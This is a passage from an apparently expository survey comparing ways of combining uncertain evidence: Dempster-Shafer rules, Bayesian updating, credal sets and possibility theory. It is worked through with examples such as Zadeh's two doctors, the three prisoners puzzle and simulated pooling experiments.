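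Li and colleagues use a more elaborate method to decide how much to trust each source. It groups past cases into contexts and examines each case in which Dempster's rule chose the wrong class. The source closest to the truth gains credit, and a source loses credit if removing it would have changed the combined result considerably. These credits determine the sources' weights within each context. The combined result mixes a weighted average with Dubois and Prade's rule, which counts for more when chaos-conflict is high.

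The experiments covered 16 datasets and eleven rival methods, eight from evidence theory and three that build ensembles of decision trees. In the main test, the evidence came from three decision trees, and in another it came from seven kinds of classifier. The table gives the average F1, a score out of 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms.

| Method | Three decision trees | Seven kinds of classifier |
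|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 85.78 | 78.43 |
| Murphy's average | 77.74 | 71.29 |
| Distance-based weights | 77.22 | 75.09 |
| Dubois and Prade's rule | 76.20 | 71.23 |
| Dempster's rule | 76.03 | 73.93 |
| Yager's rule | 74.87 | 70.66 |

Murphy's average scores higher than Dempster's rule in the first test but lower in the second, so the ranking of the established rules depends on which classifiers supply the evidence. In the second test, the best single classifier scored 76.20, higher than every established rule in the table, and the new method's lead over the next-best result shrank to half a point.

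The eight-point lead in the first test is also hard to attribute to the new ideas. Li and colleagues tested a version of their method with only the Dubois and Prade part, without the learned weights or chaos-conflict. That version scored 82.97, while Dubois and Prade's rule scored 76.20 when tested as a rival method. Most of the lead therefore comes from something else in the procedure, perhaps the way it turns masses into a choice of class. The method's results also vary unusually widely between test folds. On one four-class dataset its accuracy averaged 86% with a standard deviation of 14 points, while no rival's deviation exceeded 8.

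### What classification accuracy can establish

Accuracy depends only on which class a method ranks first. A method that gives the correct class 0.51 scores the same as one that gives it 0.99, so accuracy cannot show whether two reports of 0.6 should combine to 0.84 or stay at 0.6. It also cannot separate the effect of the combination rule from the effect of the masses. Hu and colleagues found that the masses matter far more than the discounts.

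The comparisons are also uneven, because Li and colleagues' method learns from the correct answers which sources to trust, while Dempster's rule and Murphy's average have no such information. A fairer comparison would use Dempster's rule with discount rates learned from the same cases. If that did as well, the gain would come from knowing the sources' track records, not from the new way of combining their reports.

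Zhou and colleagues tune their rules to each set of views, which is reasonable because the setting that works best is evidence about how far the views overlap. But that setting is an estimate for those classifiers on that kind of data, and another group of sources needs its own estimate.

Calibration would be a better test of the masses. An analyst can collect the cases in which the combined belief in a class was about 0.84 and count how often that class was correct. If it was correct in only 60% of them, the sources were probably repeating each other, or the analyst had overrated them. This test requires many cases with known answers, which classifier developers usually have. For two doctors who disagree about one patient, the nearest substitute is each doctor's record with earlier patients.

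## Bayesian, credal and other frameworks compared

An analyst can also replace belief functions with ordinary probabilities, sets of probability distributions, or degrees of possibility. Each framework treats Zadeh's doctors example and overlapping hypotheses differently and needs inputs that a mass function leaves out.

### When Dempster's rule agrees with Bayes' rule

Researchers compared the two rules closely in the 1980s. Hunter (2013), in *Dempster-Shafer vs. Probabilistic Logic*, first presented in 1987, proves that they agree under these conditions:

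- Both sources put their masses on the same sets, which do not overlap and together cover the frame.
- All these sets have the same prior probability.
- The two pieces of evidence are independent, given which set contains the truth.
- Each mass equals the probability of its set given that source's evidence.
- The two pieces of evidence can occur together.

Without the assumption of equal priors, Dempster's rule and Bayes' rule can reach opposite conclusions. Suppose that each of two findings, taken alone, leaves a hypothesis with a probability of 0.9. Dempster's rule combines them to give 0.99. But if the prior probability was 0.999, each finding is evidence against the hypothesis, and Bayes' rule gives 0.075.

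Hunter's most troubling case concerns a lottery with 112 participants. Someone sees that Jones's ticket matches the winning number in every visible digit, with one digit hidden. This source puts 0.1 on Jones and 0.9 on "somebody else". A second source reports that the lottery is fair, which puts 1/112 on each participant. Dempster's rule gives Jones 0.001, so a clue in his favour has cut his chance from 1 in 112 to 1 in 1,000. Bayes' rule gives him 0.1. The results differ because Dempster's rule counts the 0.9 on "somebody else" in full for each of the 111 rivals.

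The rule does give 0.1 if the mass function contains only what the clue adds. When one source is a probability distribution p, Dempster's rule reduces to

m(x) = p(x) × Pl₂(x), rescaled to sum to 1.

This is Bayes' rule with p as the prior and the other source's plausibilities as the likelihoods (the probabilities of the evidence under each hypothesis). To raise the probability that Jones won from 1/112 to 0.1, the clue must be about 12.3 times as probable if he won as if he did not. A mass of 0.919 on Jones and 0.081 on the whole frame expresses this ratio, and combining it with the fair lottery gives 0.1. Hunter's mass of 0.1 was a final opinion that already took the fair draw into account.

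Bayesian updating keeps the prior separate from what each finding adds, whereas a single number combines them. Black (2013), in the 1987 paper *Is Shafer General Bayes?*, raises the familiar objection that if two sources both give a coin a 0.25 probability of heads, Dempster's rule returns 0.1. That result is right only if the sources began at even odds and made independent observations.

A Bayesian analysis needs someone to supply the prior and the likelihoods. Shafer argued in *Two Theories of Probability* (1978) that in practice Bayesians do not have a complete distribution before the evidence arrives. They use Bayes' theorem to organise judgments they make afterwards, which he thought put their theory on a par with belief functions. This is a fair point about where the numbers come from, but it does not help an analyst who knows the base rate and uses a rule that does not require it.

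### A joint distribution for diseases that occur together

Bayes' rule also needs exclusive hypotheses, so when diseases can occur together, a Bayesian assigns probabilities to their combinations, as in the finer frame. Unlike Dempster-Shafer theory, the Bayesian approach requires a prior probability for each combination.

For Zadeh's patient, suppose that tumour, meningitis and concussion each occur independently in 10% of a hospital's patients, and that this patient has at least one of them. Doctor 1's finding is 99 times as likely with a tumour as without one, and Doctor 2's finding is 99 times as likely with a concussion as without one. Neither finding bears on meningitis. The calculation multiplies the prior probability of each combination by 99 if it includes a tumour and by 99 again if it includes a concussion, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The combination of tumour and concussion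 without meningitis has a prior probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 and a posterior probability of 0.761.

The next table also shows what happens if combinations of diseases are rarer than independence would imply.

| Combinations occur | Tumour | Concussion | Both of these | Meningitis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as often as chance predicts | 0.922 | 0.922 | 0.846 | 0.101 |
| a tenth as often | 0.686 | 0.686 | 0.376 | 0.047 |
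| a hundredth as often | 0.526 | 0.526 | 0.057 | 0.011 |
| never | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0 | 0.005 |

If the diseases are independent, meningitis stays near its base rate because neither doctor learned anything about it. Without a prior, the finer frame gave meningitis a belief of 0.02, a plausibility of 1 and a betting probability of 0.51. The prior replaces the wide interval from 0.02 to 1 with a single probability.

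The rate at which diseases occur together plays the same role as the non-exclusive degree u in D number theory, but a hospital can calculate it from its records. However, the table of probabilities doubles in size with every added disease, as the finer frame does. A Bayesian must therefore either assume that many diseases are independent or supply far more probabilities than anyone has.

### Sets of probability distributions

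A single probability distribution expresses ignorance poorly. Halpern (2018), in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty*, considers a coin of unknown bias. Anyone who gives heads a probability of 1/2 and treats the tosses as independent must be more than 99.9% sure that a million tosses will produce between 498,000 and 502,000 heads, but a person who knows nothing about the coin has no grounds for that confidence.

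The alternative is a credal set, a set of probability distributions. For the coin, the set contains one distribution for each possible bias. A proposition's lower and upper probabilities are its lowest and highest probabilities across the set. When evidence arrives, the analyst conditions each distribution on it by the ordinary rule.

An analyst who thinks that one of Zadeh's doctors is right can put both doctors' distributions, and all mixtures of them, into a credal set. The probabilities of tumour and concussion then each range from 0 to 0.99, and the probability of meningitis is exactly 0.01. But if the analyst treats the two reports as independent evidence and multiplies them, meningitis becomes certain, as it does under Dempster's rule, because each doctor gives zero probability to the other's main diagnosis.

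Every belief function gives the lower probabilities of some credal set, but some credal sets have no matching belief function. Black's example is two independently tossed coins, each at least as likely to land heads as tails. The lower probability that the first coin lands heads is 0.5, that the coins match is 0.5, and that both happen is 0.25. A belief function with these values would have to give "the first lands heads or the coins match" at least 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. But that event's lower probability is 0.5, because the first coin could be fair while the second always lands heads.

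Probability bounds alone can also lose information. Halpern compares two bags of 100 red, blue and yellow marbles. One has at most 50 blue and at most 50 yellow marbles, while the other has equal numbers of blue and yellow. Every proposition about a drawn marble has the same bounds for both bags. If someone reports that the marble is not red, the probability of blue can be anything from 0 to 1 for the first bag but is exactly 1/2 for the second. A mass function with 0.5 on "red or blue" and 0.5 on "red or yellow" matches the bounds of both bags, and conditioning it on "not red" with Dempster's rule gives blue 1/2 in both cases.

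### The three prisoners

A version of the prisoners puzzle shows more clearly how the two ways of updating differ. A fair lottery pardons one of three prisoners, a, b and c, and the other two will die. Prisoner a asks the guard to name one prisoner, b or c, who will die, and the guard truthfully names b. What is the chance now that a was pardoned?

Fagin and Halpern (2013), in *A New Approach to Updating Beliefs*, first presented in 1990, describe each situation by who has the pardon and whom the guard names:

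| Pardoned | Guard names | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | α/3 |
| a | c | (1 − α)/3 |
| b | c | 1/3 |
| c | b | 1/3 |

The puzzle does not give α, the chance that the guard names b when a has the pardon and either name would be true. After the guard names b, only the first and last rows remain, and a's chance is

(α/3) / (α/3 + 1/3) = α / (1 + α).

This is 0 if the guard would always have named c, 1/3 if he chooses at random, and 1/2 if he would always have named b. The credal answer is therefore the interval from 0 to 1/2.

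The belief function assigns mass 1/3 to the first two rows as a set, without dividing it between them, and 1/3 to each of the other rows. Dempster's rule intersects these sets with "the guard names b". The first set shrinks to its first row and keeps its whole 1/3, the third row is eliminated, and the last row keeps its 1/3. After rescaling, the belief and plausibility of a are both 1/2.

Fagin and Halpern give a formula for each method. For a proposition A and evidence B, the upper values are

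credal: Pl(A and B) / (Pl(A and B) + Bel(not-A and B))

Dempster: Pl(A and B) / Pl(B)

The credal formula gives the highest probability of A given B under any single distribution. Dempster's formula divides the highest probability of "A and B" by the highest probability of B. Both give an upper value of 1/2 here, but the lower values differ. The credal lower value is 0, while Dempster's is 1/2, which is 1 minus the 1/2 that his formula gives to "a dies".

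Fagin and Halpern trace the result of Dempster's rule to the hidden assumption that the guard names b whenever he truthfully can (α = 1). If he had named c, the same calculation would again have given 1/2 for a, on the assumption that he names c whenever he can. These assumptions conflict when a has the pardon, because the guard could then name either b or c but names only one. *Updating Probabilities* (2014) gives the general condition that striking out the excluded prisoner and rescaling is correct only if the guard was equally likely to give that answer under each remaining possibility. In this puzzle the condition cannot hold for both of his possible answers.

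Gong and Meng (2017) call the consequence a sure loss in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*. Before the guard speaks, prisoner a believes he has a 2/3 probability of dying, so he will pay 0.65 for a ticket that pays 1 if he dies. Afterwards, whichever name he hears, he will pay 0.45 for a ticket that pays 1 if he lives. The two tickets cost him 1.10 and together pay 1, so he loses 0.10 whether he lives or dies.

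The credal rule can never cause such a loss. According to Gong and Meng, this is why Walley and others accept it as the only coherent way to update. But it also gives an odd result. Before the guard spoke, a's chance was exactly 1/3, and either answer widens it to the interval from 0 to 1/2. Gong and Meng call this dilation. They add that the intervals for the two answers are misleading if read separately, because both depend on the same α. If a's chance is 1/2 after one answer, it must be 0 after the other.

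An interval can still be enough for a decision. Suppose a may trade fates with c after the guard names b. His chance of a pardon is at most 1/2 and c's is at least 1/2, so trading cannot lower his chance, whatever α is. This is the Monty Hall problem with a pardon in place of the car.

The credal rule has more difficulty with complete ignorance. Gong and Meng prove that if a proposition's probability can be anything from 0 to 1, updating on evidence with a positive lower probability leaves that range unchanged. For example, if the credal set for a coin contains every bias from 0 to 1, no number of tosses narrows the range for the chance of heads, because a distribution that puts all its probability on one bias still does so after the tosses. Dempster's rule, by contrast, gives the interval from 6/11 to 7/11 after six heads in ten tosses. Users of credal sets therefore have to exclude some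 distributions at the start.

### Can Bel and Pl be bounds on a probability?

Belief and plausibility bound the probabilities that fit a single mass function, but these bounds may no longer hold after Dempster's rule is applied. In the prisoners' case, Bel and Pl are both 1/2, yet a's probability is 1/3 if the guard chooses at random. The interval has shrunk to a single point that isn't the right value. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist and critic of the theory, used the puzzle to show how much precision can be lost this way. He reports in *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"* that most of his discussants agreed that belief functions do not represent ignorance as an interval of possible probabilities. Some of them still valued belief functions as a quick approximation to calculations with such intervals.

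Smets (2013), in *The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model*, first presented in 1990, replies that he never claimed his version of the theory bounds anything. It assumes no probability distribution over the answers, known or unknown. *Practical Uses of Belief Functions* (2013) attributes most errors in the literature to confusing this view with lower probabilities or with Dempster's original model.

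Smets illustrates the difference with an army camp that has three posts. An officer picks one of three soldiers at random to guard the camp. Soldier 1 always goes to post 1 or 2, soldier 2 may go to any post, and soldier 3 always goes to post 1. An attacker sees that post 2 is empty. Dempster's rule gives post 1 a belief of 2/3, from soldiers 1 and 3. The credal lower bound is 1/2, because soldier 1 might always choose post 2 and soldier 2 might always choose post 3. If so, the guard could not be soldier 1, and the other two would be equally likely.

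The philosopher Isaac Levi had insisted that such an observation should change the probabilities assigned to the soldiers. Smets answers that nobody has a probability distribution for the soldiers' choice of post, so the observation gives no reason to favour one soldier over another. He concedes that anyone who accepts such a distribution should use upper and lower probabilities instead.

The reply rebuts the charge of bad bounds, but it does not protect a bettor from losing money. Smets's own betting probability that a will be pardoned is 1/3 before the guard speaks and 1/2 after either answer, so a would still buy both tickets and lose 0.10.

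According to Gong and Meng, Shafer answers that conditioning makes sense only with a protocol, which specifies what a person could have learned as well as what they did learn. The puzzle lacks a protocol because it doesn't specify how the guard chooses. Fagin and Halpern make a related concession, that Dempster's rule is more appropriate when belief functions represent evidence than when they generalise probability.

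Gong and Meng use another puzzle to show how much the answer depends on the protocol. A boxer will fight a wrestler, nobody knows anything about their chances, and someone tosses a fair coin. A witness says that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. Dempster's rule gives the boxer a probability of 1/2. The credal rule allows any probability from 0 to 1 for the boxer winning, and also for the coin having landed heads. If the witness saw both events and noticed that they matched, the credal answer is sensible, since the result might depend on the coin in any way. If the coin decides the fight, the boxer's chance is 1/2, as Dempster's rule gives.

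This corresponds to a distinction that *Jeffrey's rule of conditioning generalized to belief functions* (2013) credits to Dubois and Prade, between revision, which takes in new information, and focusing, which only turns attention to a narrower group of cases.

### Possibility theory

Degrees of possibility need not sum to 1, so two incompatible hypotheses can both be fully possible. Such a report corresponds to a mass function with nested focal sets, whose plausibilities equal the degrees of possibility. If Zadeh's Doctor 1 finds a tumour fully possible, meningitis possible to degree 0.01 and concussion impossible, the masses are 0.99 on {T} and 0.01 on {T, M}.

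The two basic ways to combine reports take the smaller or the larger degree for each hypothesis:

| | Tumour | Meningitis | Concussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Doctor 2 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Smaller degree | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Smaller degree, rescaled | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Larger degree | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

Taking the minimum means assuming that both doctors are right, and it leaves meningitis as the only possible disease, as it did in Zhou and colleagues' fusion method. Taking the maximum means assuming only that at least one doctor is right, and it keeps both leading diagnoses. Choosing between the conjunctive and disjunctive rules involves the same decision, so Zadeh's problem is not limited to belief functions.

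The minimum is more prone to the problem than multiplication. Suppose each doctor raises the degree for the other's diagnosis from 0 to 0.001. Taking the minimum gives 0.001 for tumour and concussion and 0.01 for meningitis, so meningitis still leads by ten to one. Multiplying gives 0.001 for tumour and concussion and 0.0001 for meningitis, which reverses the order. The minimum gives meningitis the same degree whether one doctor doubts it or both do, so it ignores the combined effect of two independent doubts.

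### Matching the rule to the situation

In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (August 2026) ask what process would have to generate the reports for each pooling rule to give the right probability. They simulate "worlds" in which two sources report on a yes-or-no question and the correct probability follows from how the world works.

The world for Dempster's rule is his construction for Betty and Sally, with one source that supports a claim and one that opposes it. Each has decisive evidence with a certain probability, and the simulation discards every draw in which both do and draws again. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, it discards 24% of the draws:

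| Remaining case | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the supporter has decisive evidence | 0.8 × 0.7 / 0.76 | 0.737 |
| Only the opponent has it | 0.2 × 0.3 / 0.76 | 0.079 |
| Neither has it | 0.2 × 0.7 / 0.76 | 0.184 |

Belief in the claim is 0.737, plausibility is 0.921, and the betting probability is 0.829. The simulated frequencies were 0.736, 0.921 and 0.829.

Tammet and colleagues then measure how much worse a bettor does with the wrong rule. The bettor divides all their money between yes and no in proportion to the combined probability, at even odds. The score is the average growth of the bettor's money per round, in bits, where one bit means the money doubles. Each test runs for 100,000 rounds. In the table, a is the strength of the support and b the strength of the opposition.

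| World | Correct rule | Its score | A mismatched rule | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ambiguous question with two equally likely meanings, one report for each | average | 0.060 | multiply and rescale | −0.025 |
| Two independent findings, even prior | multiply and rescale | 0.415 | average | 0.326 |
| Each objection refutes one supporting item | (a − b) / (1 − b) | 0.140 | a × (1 − b) | 0.051 |
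| Support and opposition arise independently | a × (1 − b) | 0.074 | (a − b) / (1 − b) | −0.023 |
| Contradicting sources, never both decisive | betting probability from Dempster's rule | 0.227 | (a − b) / (1 − b) | 0.065 |

For two probability distributions, Dempster's rule is the same as "multiply and rescale", which is correct for independent findings but loses money on the ambiguous question. The third and fourth worlds have identical inputs but need different rules, because they differ only in how the opposing evidence works. A further test repeats the second world with a prior of 0.3. Multiplying without a correction counts the prior twice and scores 0.302, while the rule that divides it out once scores 0.358.

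The tests also show why classification accuracy reveals little about these rules. Four of them, including the average and the rescaled product, exceed 1/2 exactly when the two reports sum to more than 1. For reports of 0.3 and 0.8, the average is 0.55 and the rescaled product is 0.63, so both lead to "yes".

Tammet and colleagues recommend that, before choosing a rule, analysts settle what the numbers represent, how the sources or events are related, and, if some evidence opposes the claim, how that opposition works. For example, two reports may give probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8 for two events that can both happen, such as flu and pneumonia. The probability of at least one is 0.8 if the rarer event happens only together with the other, 0.86 if they are independent, and up to 1 if they tend to exclude each other.

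The last row of the table supports Dempster's rule less strongly than it seems to. When neither source has decisive evidence, the simulation decides the outcome with a fair coin, which is also what the betting probability assumes. If only 10% of the claims without decisive evidence from either source were true, the correct probability would be 0.755, closer to the belief of 0.737 than to the betting probability of 0.829.

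The simulations also cover only two sources and yes-or-no questions. The answers to such questions always exclude each other, so the simulations do not test the rule on overlapping hypotheses. Each simulated world also has a known mechanism, whereas for real sources, Tammet and colleagues say, an analyst may need calibration data, estimates of how far the sources' errors depend on each other, and records of which evidence they share.
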